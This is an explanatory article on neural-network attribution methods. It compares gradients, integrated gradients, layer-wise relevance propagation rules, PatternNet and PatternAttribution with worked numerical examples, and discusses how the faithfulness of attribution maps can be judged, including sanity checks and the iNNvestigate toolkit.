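# Comparing attribution methods on the same neural network: layer-wise relevance propagation, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the problem of judging faithfulness

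## What attribution methods claim to show

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine learning model a score for its part in one of the model's outputs. When the model classifies photographs, the features are pixels, and the scores laid out over the photograph form an attribution map, which most software draws as a heatmap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor who can see which part of the scan led to the prediction has some means of judging the model's strengths and weaknesses. Many such methods exist, and they produce different maps for the same network and image, so the doctor needs to know which map, if any, reflects what the network did.

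### How an image classifier arrives at a score

Much of the work on attribution maps concerns convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a colour image 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 grids of weights over the image, each seven pixels by seven. At each position, a unit called a neuron multiplies the pixel values by the weights in one grid and adds up the products. The neuron's weight vector is called its filter. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

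Four more convolutional layers do much the same to the output of the layer below. Next come fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The last of these produces one number, called a logit, for each of 1,000 classes, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training on 1.3 million labelled images adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest. In 2013 this took Zeiler and Fergus about twelve days on one graphics card. Attribution methods are applied after training, when the weights are fixed.

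An attribution map is computed for one image and one class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the input as a list of features x₁ to x_N and the score for class c as S_c(x). The map is a list of N numbers, one per feature. In the usual colouring, red marks features that raise the score and blue marks features that lower it. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, points out that the score can be the logit or the softmax probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

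### The methods that recur

The most direct way to find out whether part of an image matters to a classifier is to cover it, a procedure called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one picture of a dog with a ball, the network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. Occlusion requires running the network again for every position, and the result depends on the size of the square.

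The **gradient** takes much less computation, because one backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. It measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount, ∂S_c/∂xᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model, S = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

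**Gradient times input** multiplies each of these derivatives by the value of the pixel. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000, so gradient times input ranks the first higher. They call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that in images where zero encodes black, multiplying by the input means a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map, even if the network recognised the ball correctly.

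Both methods fail when the network has saturated, that is, when a feature has already had its full effect and a small further change makes no difference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a reference input that represents absent information, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the reference. In the example, with a reference of 0, the average gradient is one half and the difference is 2, so x receives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the reference.

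*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced **DeepLIFT**, which also needs a reference input. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the reference and propagates the differences back through the network in a single pass. The user picks the reference in both methods, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose it by asking what they want to measure differences against.

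**SmoothGrad** aims to reduce the speckle in gradient maps of photographs. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to people. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

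**DeConvNet**, the method of Zeiler and Fergus, and **Guided Backpropagation** send a signal backward through the network, as gradient computation does, but handle the ReLU differently. In the ordinary gradient, a ReLU passes a value back only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward run. DeConvNet ignores that input and passes a value back only if the value itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both to be positive, and *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced it, reports cleaner images than DeConvNet's. Shrikumar and colleagues note that both methods can miss features that count against a class.

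**Grad-CAM** uses the gradients of a class score at the last convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the result as a coarse map of the regions that matter for that class. **LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the weights. It switches parts of the input on and off, records the outputs, and fits them with a simple linear model whose coefficients become the scores. **SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

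### Function, signal and attribution

Some of the disagreement between maps comes from methods that do not set out to display the same thing. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, make this point with a model small enough to work out by hand. Each data point has two features. The quantity of interest, y, enters only the first, and an unrelated disturbance, ε, enters both:

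x₁ = y + ε, x₂ = ε

A linear model that has to recover y learns the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second feature from the first removes the disturbance. If y is 0.5 and ε is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5.

One could draw the weights, (1, −1). Kindermans and colleagues call this the function because it describes the operation that extracts the output from the data. One could instead draw the signal, the part of the input that carries information about the output, which here is (0.5, 0). The rest of the input, (2, 2), is the distractor, which the model has to cancel. Or one could draw how much each component of the signal contributes to the output. Multiplying each component by its weight again gives (0.5, 0), but only because the first weight is 1. Kindermans and colleagues use the word "attribution" only for this last quantity, a narrower use than the common one.

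The second feature thus scores −1 when a method shows the function and 0 when it shows the signal, and both scores are correct. The model uses x₂ to remove noise from x₁, but x₂ alone carries no information about y.

In this scheme, the gradient shows the function. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are meant to show the signal, as is PatternNet, which Kindermans and colleagues propose. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward among the neurons of each layer, and PatternAttribution, their second proposal, are meant to show the attribution. Their scheme, as they set it out, does not include DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

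Kindermans and colleagues advise comparing methods only within the same group. Their accompanying figure splits the methods more coarsely, showing the gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet as pictures in the colours of the original image, and LRP and PatternAttribution as heatmaps of each pixel's contribution. A gradient map and an LRP map show different quantities, like the 10 and the $10,000 for the second investment, so it makes little sense to ask which is better.

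Grouping methods by their aim does not solve the problem, because a method can miss its aim. On the two-feature model, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation both return the weights, (1, −1), when the signal they are meant to recover is (0.5, 0). Gradient times input returns (2.5, −2), which adds up to the correct output, but the distractor contributes to both values. Kindermans and colleagues draw this conclusion in a paper that offers replacements for the methods it criticises, and a two-feature linear model is much simpler than a network trained on ImageNet. Still, a linear model is a very simple neural network, and it is fair to expect a method to work on it.

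### Faithful and plausible maps

The doctor with the scan needs a faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The worst case in that paper is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Its example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

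Guided Backpropagation produces crisp maps that tend to trace the outline of the object, which is what most people would hope to see. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. The Guided Backpropagation map still showed the bird. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces a strikingly similar picture. A map that stays the same when everything the network learned is removed cannot be evidence of how the network recognises juncos, however well it fits the bird. The result does depend on how the test is set up. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes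 a later version, which uses images that combine several objects.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model did.

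### Why there is no answer key

Anyone with full access to a trained network can read every weight and every intermediate value it computes for a given photograph. But no one has a list of the scores that the photograph's pixels should receive. The training data include labels such as "junco" but don't record which pixels should lead a network to them.

Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also reject human-made answer keys, such as annotations of the parts of an input that ought to matter, because a model can be right for strange reasons, or wrong, and a faithful explanation has to show that. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlights the leaf. The method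 may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Smilkov and colleagues set out to remove the speckle from gradient maps, but they concede that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. Ancona and colleagues add that viewers tend to favour maps that match their expectations over those from methods that may be more faithful to the network.

Attribution scores can remain open to choice even when the function is fully known. For example, min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers, so its output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients credit the whole change to x₁, since only x₁ limits the result, while the Shapley value credits half to each number. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The problem arises because the two numbers act together,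 but the map gives each a single score. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for five methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The scores of every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only where the model behaves linearly, and there all five methods agree.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They argue that researchers should instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Answering that question still requires a measure of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

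The evidence on faithfulness is therefore indirect. Feature-removal tests delete pixels in the order the map ranks them and measure the change in the network's output or accuracy. Parameter-randomization tests replace the trained weights with random numbers, as in the junco example, and check whether the map changes. A related test shifts every input by a constant without changing the network's decisions, and checks that the map stays the same. Ground-truth benchmarks use data or models built so that researchers know in advance which features the map should highlight. Theoretical work defines properties that any acceptable method should have and proves which methods have them. Interviews with practitioners show what people do when two maps conflict, but they provide little evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

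## How layer-wise relevance propagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution compute their maps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), PatternNet and PatternAttribution all run the network once forward on an image and once backward, as gradient computation does. In the backward pass, gradient computation multiplies by the network's weights at each layer. Each of the other three methods multiplies by its own set of numbers instead, which is why their maps differ. LRP computes these numbers from the weights and the image, while PatternNet and PatternAttribution also need statistics from a large set of training images.

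### From a logit down to the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to split a classifier's output into pixel scores that add up to it. Suppose the logit for "junco" is 12. LRP gives that output neuron a relevance of 12 and all other output neurons 0. It divides the 12 among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on to the pixels. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares.

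The total has to stay the same at every layer, which Bach and colleagues liken to a conservation law:

12 = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the pixels

A pixel with a score of 0.3 thus accounts for 0.3 of the 12 points, and a pixel with a score of −0.3 lowers the total by 0.3.

Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy this requirement, and some are useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The scores add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no input could count against a class with a positive score. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints and say that algorithms with different results may satisfy them. Readers need to know which rule produced a heatmap labelled "LRP" to understand what it shows.

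Negative scores matter even for simple images. Bach and colleagues point out that the evidence for a handwritten "1" includes both its vertical bar and the absence of the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a "7". The empty area can receive relevance only if its pixels have nonzero values. In their first experiment on digits, they shifted the pixel values to average zero, which gave blank pixels a small nonzero value.

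### Rules for dividing relevance

Take a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ. On the forward run, each neuron i below it contributed its output times a weight, zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. These contributions and the neuron's bias bⱼ, a constant learned in training, add up to zⱼ. The z rule divides Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The ReLU that follows the sum has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives an intuitive argument for using the product of weight and input, which is that a feature should count as relevant if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. The weight alone reflects only how the classifier reacts to the feature, not whether the feature is present.

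The z rule breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.99, then zⱼ is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 500 and −499. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 45 and −45. They now add up to 0.09, so the stabilizer has absorbed about nine tenths of the relevance. Biases also absorb relevance, under both this rule and the z rule, so the pixel scores of a real network rarely add up exactly to the logit.

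The alpha-beta rule avoids the small denominator by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) uses this notation and gives α = 2 and β = 1 as the most common setting. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions and becomes the z-plus rule.

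The rules can produce quite different results for a single neuron. Suppose it has no bias, a relevance of 3, and three inputs that contribute 6, 3 and −6.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −4.5 | 2.25 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| z-plus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The third input lowered the neuron's activation more than the second raised it, yet z-plus assigns it no relevance. A map computed with z-plus at every layer cannot show evidence against a class with a positive score. Sixt and colleagues also found that such maps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

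People often use different rules for different layers. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers of an image classifier and the alpha-beta rule, with α = 1 and β = 0, to its convolutional layers. The medical study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* divides the rules the same way for networks that classify tissue images, with ε = 1. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, report that the epsilon rule works well for language, while other rules suit convolutional layers better, citing Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) among others.

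Alber writes that experiments showed it is useful to apply different rules in different parts of a network, but also that explanation methods have no clear metric for choosing such settings. If someone picks the mixture of rules that gives the most convincing heatmaps, the heatmaps' appearance is no longer evidence for the method.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and its root point

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, is a way to derive such rules. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from the point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, which is then called a root point, the output is approximately the sum of the slope-times-distance terms, one for each input.

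Bach and colleagues had considered doing this for a whole classifier and explained why a good root point is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original image, so a person would learn nothing from the difference between them. Another option is to move in a straight line toward an image of a different class until the score reaches zero, but for photographs that line is likely to pass through inputs that don't look like natural images.

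Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time. For an active neuron with weights w, inputs x and relevance r, it needs a root point x₀ with w·x₀ = 0, and it gives input i the share

rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) / (w·x) · r

Each choice of root point produces a rule. Setting x₀ to zero for every input gives the z rule. Choosing the root point nearest to x, which is reached by moving along the weight vector, gives the w-squared rule, under which each input receives a share proportional to wᵢ², whatever its value. The z-plus rule comes from shrinking only the inputs that contribute positively, all by the same fraction, until the output is zero. In the example with contributions of 6, 3 and −6, the first two fall by a third, to 4 and 2, and the differences of 2 and 1 are the shares in the last row of the table.

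According to Sixt and colleagues, the choice of rule depends on the range of a layer's inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition uses z-plus for layers that follow a ReLU, whose inputs cannot be negative, and w-squared where inputs can take any value. A third rule covers inputs with fixed bounds, such as pixels. The framework makes explicit a rule's assumption that x₀ fairly represents an input without what is being detected, but it does not establish that the assumption holds for a given network.

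### Why the z rule gives gradient times input

In a network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP with the z rule produces the same map as gradient times input, which can be proved in a few lines. Sixt and colleagues credit the result to separate papers by Shrikumar, Kindermans, Ancona and their colleagues.

Let aⱼ be the output of neuron j and gⱼ the gradient of the class score with respect to aⱼ. Assume that the neuron's relevance is their product, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. If the neuron is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ. The z rule divides by zⱼ, and the two cancel:

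Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

Inactive neurons contribute nothing to the sum, because they have no relevance to pass on and because the ReLU blocks their gradient. The remaining sum is the chain rule for the gradient with respect to xᵢ, so the relevance of neuron i is again its value times its gradient. Repeating the step layer by layer extends this result to the pixels. Max-pooling doesn't change it, since both methods send everything to the input with the largest value.

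Agreement between the two maps on such a network is therefore not evidence for either. Like gradient times input, the z rule assigns no relevance to pixels whose value is zero, even if the output depends on them. The proof doesn't carry over to other activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent in the digit network of Bach and colleagues, whose output divided by its input is not its slope. It also doesn't carry over to the alpha-beta and z-plus rules, where zⱼ no longer cancels.

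### Attention layers

The rules above assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For each token (a word or piece of a word), an attention layer computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares queries with keys and applies a softmax to obtain attention weights, then averages the values using those weights.

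*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then flows to the values, and none reaches the queries and keys, which determine how much weight each token gets. The method also treats as a constant the standard deviation by which a normalization layer divides its inputs.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so half goes to the attention weights. To carry that half back through the softmax, they expand it at the actual input:

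Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here R′ is the relevance that arrives at the softmax's outputs, sᵢ is output i, and xᵢ is input i. The rule does not preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues, who developed the method, defend this by noting that a softmax over N inputs returns 1/N for each even when every input is zero, so part of its output acts like a bias and belongs to no input. They blame stricter conservation for the numerical instability of most earlier variants, and they report that in their own comparison, their method produced more faithful maps than competing methods did on language and vision transformers.

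Later work has mostly made the procedure simpler to run. Arras and colleagues rewrote it as gradient times input with altered derivatives at certain layers, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses such a formula for forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the record of individual operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) deals with the position of tokens, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with removing one input at a time.

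### What a filter shows about a linear model

Kindermans and colleagues base their criticism of LRP on the two-feature model from the previous section, with x₁ = y + ε, x₂ = ε and weights (1, −1). If y is 1 and ε is 2, the input (3, 2) is the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (2, 2), and the output is 1.

The product of the weights with the distractor's direction, (1, 1), must be zero, and their product with the signal's direction, (1, 0), must be one. If the distractor entered the second feature at double strength, its direction would be (1, 2) and the weights would have to change to (1, −0.5), even though the signal's direction had not changed. The direction of the weights therefore depends mainly on the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the weights alone are not enough to tell which part of the input produces the output.

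Deep Taylor decomposition is a way to compare methods by their choice of root point x₀, an input for which the neuron's output is zero. The distractor is such an input, so choosing x₀ amounts to guessing the distractor, and x − x₀ is the corresponding guess at the signal. The z rule sets x₀ to zero and so treats the entire input as signal. The w-squared rule assumes that the signal lies along the filter.

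| Method | Assumed signal | Scores for x = (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | (1, −1) |
| z rule | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| w-squared rule | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last three rows each sum to the output of 1, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. The z-plus rule, which is not in the table, would also return (1, 0), but only by chance. If ε is −2 instead of 2, the input is (−1, −2) and the output is still 1, but z-plus assigns all the relevance to the second feature.

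This argument would matter little if real networks had no distractors to cancel. No choice of weights can subtract random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and Kindermans and colleagues note that the best filter then points in the direction of the signal, so the gradient would show the signal. Photographs are full of structure, which makes distractors likely, but one has to measure whether the filters of a trained classifier point away from the signal.

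### Learning the pattern from data

Requiring that the estimated signal produce the right output does not determine it, since infinitely many directions satisfy that condition. Kindermans and colleagues add a second requirement: what remains after removing the signal should carry no information about the output. They first assume that the signal is proportional to the neuron's output, S(x) = a·y, where the vector a is the pattern. The remainder is x − a·y, and its covariance with y has to be zero:

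cov[x, y] − a · var(y) = 0

which gives

a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

Each entry of the pattern is thus the slope from regressing that input on the neuron's output. Kindermans and colleagues point out that Haufe and colleagues (2014) had arrived at the same formula for linear models of brain recordings.

As an example, let y be 1 or −1 and ε be 2 or −2, in all four combinations. The inputs are (3, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Multiplying each by its y gives (3, 2), (−1, −2), (−1, −2) and (3, 2), which average to (1, 0). Since all the means are zero and the variance of y is 1, this average is the pattern, and it matches the true direction of the signal. The second feature gets zero because its average is zero for each value of y.

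When a neuron's sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero whatever the exact value, so the filter only has to cancel the distractors that occur when the neuron is active. A single pattern for all images would mix the active and inactive cases, so the two-component estimator uses one pattern, a₊, for inputs that activate the neuron and another, a₋, for the rest.

To find them, Kindermans and colleagues split the covariance into the part from active cases and the part from inactive ones, and require the signal to match the data in each part separately. Writing E₊ for an average over the active cases and E for an average over all cases, the condition for the active part is

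E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y] = E₊[sy] − E₊[s]·E[y]

Inserting s = a₊y and solving for the pattern gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[xy] − w·E₊[x]·E[y])

The numerator is a vector, and the denominator is the dot product of that vector with the filter, which scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is analogous. Although the ReLU discards the inactive cases, the estimator must still model them, because otherwise one could tell from the remainder whether the neuron had fired. In the four-point example, the active cases are (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and a₊ is again (1, 0).

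### The two backward passes

Once the patterns are known, PatternNet and PatternAttribution need only small changes to the gradient computation. At each layer, the gradient computation multiplies the incoming vector by the weights. PatternNet multiplies by the patterns instead and produces an estimate of the signal in the colours of the input image. PatternAttribution multiplies by each weight times the matching entry of the pattern, w ⊙ a₊, and produces a heatmap of contributions. In both methods, an inactive ReLU blocks the value passed back through it, as it does for the gradient. Alber's code for PatternAttribution reuses his code for PatternNet and changes only the array it multiplies by.

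For the input (3, 2), PatternNet returns the pattern times the output, (1, 0) · 1 = (1, 0). PatternAttribution multiplies this by the weights, (1 · 1, −1 · 0), which also gives (1, 0). The results differ when the weight on the signal is not 1. If the data had x₁ = 2y + ε, with x₂ as before, the filter would be (0.5, −0.5) and the pattern (2, 0). For an output of 1, PatternNet would return (2, 0), the size of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution would return (1, 0), the signal's contribution to the output.

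Because w·a₊ = 1, the shares that a neuron passes down add up to its own relevance, so PatternAttribution meets LRP's conservation requirement. Unlike the shares under the z rule, these shares are the same for every image, because they depend only on the trained weights and on patterns computed from the training data. A new image affects the map only through the size of the output, which neurons are active and which values pooling keeps.

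Kindermans and colleagues used half of the training set to estimate the patterns for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. This took three to four hours on four graphics cards. After that, each map takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The derivation covers one neuron at a time, and the full map combines the results for all neurons. Like LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, this approach assumes that correct explanations of the parts add up to a correct explanation of the network. Sixt and colleagues question this assumption because they found that PatternAttribution, like the z-plus rule, loses most of the information from later layers.

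### Measuring the signal in VGG-16

To test whether filters point away from the signal in a real network, Kindermans and colleagues defined a quality measure called ρ (rho) for any method S of estimating a neuron's signal:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

Subtracting the estimated signal from the input leaves a remainder. The score ρ is 1 minus the highest correlation that any weighting v of this remainder has with the neuron's output. In the four-point example, the pattern leaves a remainder of (ε, ε), which has no correlation with y, so ρ is 1. The filter leaves 0.5y + ε in both features, which has a correlation of about 0.24 with y, so ρ is about 0.76.

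For VGG-16, "Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" fitted the signal estimators on the first half of the training set and the vectors v on the second half, then computed ρ on the 50,000 validation images. It compared the filter with the one-pattern estimator, the two-component estimator and random directions. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filter removed some in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Both pattern-based estimators removed much more in every layer. They performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

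The patterns unsurprisingly score best, since Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising ρ, though they did check the result on new images. The filter's poor score is more informative, because DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation assume that the signal lies along the filter. For most layers of VGG-16, this assumption is hardly better than a guess.

However, ρ cannot reveal problems with the z rule, because that rule treats the whole input as signal and leaves no remainder from which to predict anything. More generally, ρ penalises an estimator for leaving signal in the remainder but not for including distractor in the signal. The second experiment, which covers up image patches in the order of their scores, does include the z rule. PatternAttribution with the two-component estimator did best in that experiment by a wide margin.

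### Whether (3, −2) is a mistake

Kindermans and colleagues regard the z rule's scores of (3, −2) as contaminated by the distractor. They argue that the forward pass cancels the distractor but multiplying by the input puts it back into the map, which also makes LRP heatmaps of photographs look noisy.

But the model computes 1 · 3 + (−1) · 2, and (3, −2) lists the two terms of that sum. Sixt and colleagues define the relevance of a linear model's inputs as w ⊙ x, the product of weight and input. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of how people walk, calls it apparent that each input contributes its weight times its value. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value also return (3, −2) for this model if the reference input is (0, 0). On this view, (3, −2) needs no correction. Setting the second feature to zero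 would raise the output from 1 to 3, so the feature lowered the output by 2, which PatternAttribution's score of 0 does not show.

Kindermans and colleagues could reply that the input (3, 0) cannot occur, because y lies between −1 and 1 in their data and this input would require y to be 3. When the second feature changes, the first changes too unless a change in y offsets it, so the effect of changing only the second feature describes a situation the model will not meet. A user can observe that the second feature carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and some later benchmarks count any score it receives as an error.

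The drawback of this reply is that the scores can change when the data change, even if the model does not. If the weights stay at (1, −1) but the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the covariance formula gives a pattern of (0.5, −0.5), and PatternAttribution's scores for the input (3, 2) change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The scores change only because different images were used to estimate the pattern.

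Read strictly, Shanklin and colleagues' definition of faithfulness favours (3, −2), because these scores depend only on the model and the input. It is less clear that a doctor looking at a scan would be better off with them. If the second feature were the overall brightness of the image, which the model subtracts, the doctor would see from (3, −2) that brightness counted heavily against the diagnosis, and could easily take this to mean that bright scans belong to healthier patients. PatternAttribution would avoid that misunderstanding, but an engineer who relied on it would not learn that a fault in the brightness reading could change the diagnosis.

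## Toolkits that run many methods on one network

Comparing attribution methods on a network as large as VGG-16 takes software, so two maps can differ because of the code as well as the methods. In *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2019), Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that theory had not settled which method was best, so researchers had to compare them by experiment. But many methods had no reference implementation, a version of the code that others can treat as the standard. Their library, iNNvestigate, put eleven methods behind one interface and included the first reference implementation of PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP or the two pattern methods.

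### How iNNvestigate works

The library takes a trained network built with Keras, a Python package for neural networks. The user creates an analyzer by naming a method and passing in the network, fits it to training data if the method requires it, and then runs it on new images. Of the original methods, only PatternNet and PatternAttribution require fitting. The attribution map is for the class with the highest score unless the user picks another output neuron.

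Inside the library, each method is a backward pass through the layers, and the developer of a new method writes only the part that differs from the gradient. In Alber's example, Guided Backpropagation requires only a condition that selects every layer with a ReLU and an instruction to apply another ReLU to the values passed back through those layers. The library uses the ordinary gradient everywhere else and works out the order of the layers itself. SmoothGrad is a wrapper around the gradient analyzer, and the same wrapper works with any other analyzer. Since all methods share the code that reads the network, differences between their maps are more likely to come from the methods, but a mistake in the shared code would affect every map.

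Speed matters for comparisons on thousands of images. Alber timed iNNvestigate against the LRP Toolbox, an older package, on 512 images. iNNvestigate was up to 29 times faster on the same processor and up to 510 times faster on a graphics card. Methods that need no custom backward pass are easier to program but often slower. In Alber's examples, integrated gradients takes 32 gradient computations per image, LIME takes 1,000 runs of the network, and occlusion with patches four pixels wide takes 3,136 runs.

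Alber and colleagues report that fitting the patterns for ImageNet took less than an hour on one graphics card, far less than Kindermans and colleagues had needed. The library also includes perturbation analysis, a test that removes features, because Alber and colleagues thought that judging maps by eye could lead to subjective conclusions.

They avoided the words "explaining" and "interpreting" and wrote only of "analyzing" a network. They argued that the methods have different aims and assumptions, and that the usual words add further assumptions. But Alber's later chapter on the same software, from 2019, has "explanation methods" in its title.

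### The grid of methods and networks

The main figure of the iNNvestigate paper is a grid showing each method's results on several ImageNet classifiers. Some cells are blank because the library did not yet support that method on that network, so a blank cell is not evidence that the method fails there.

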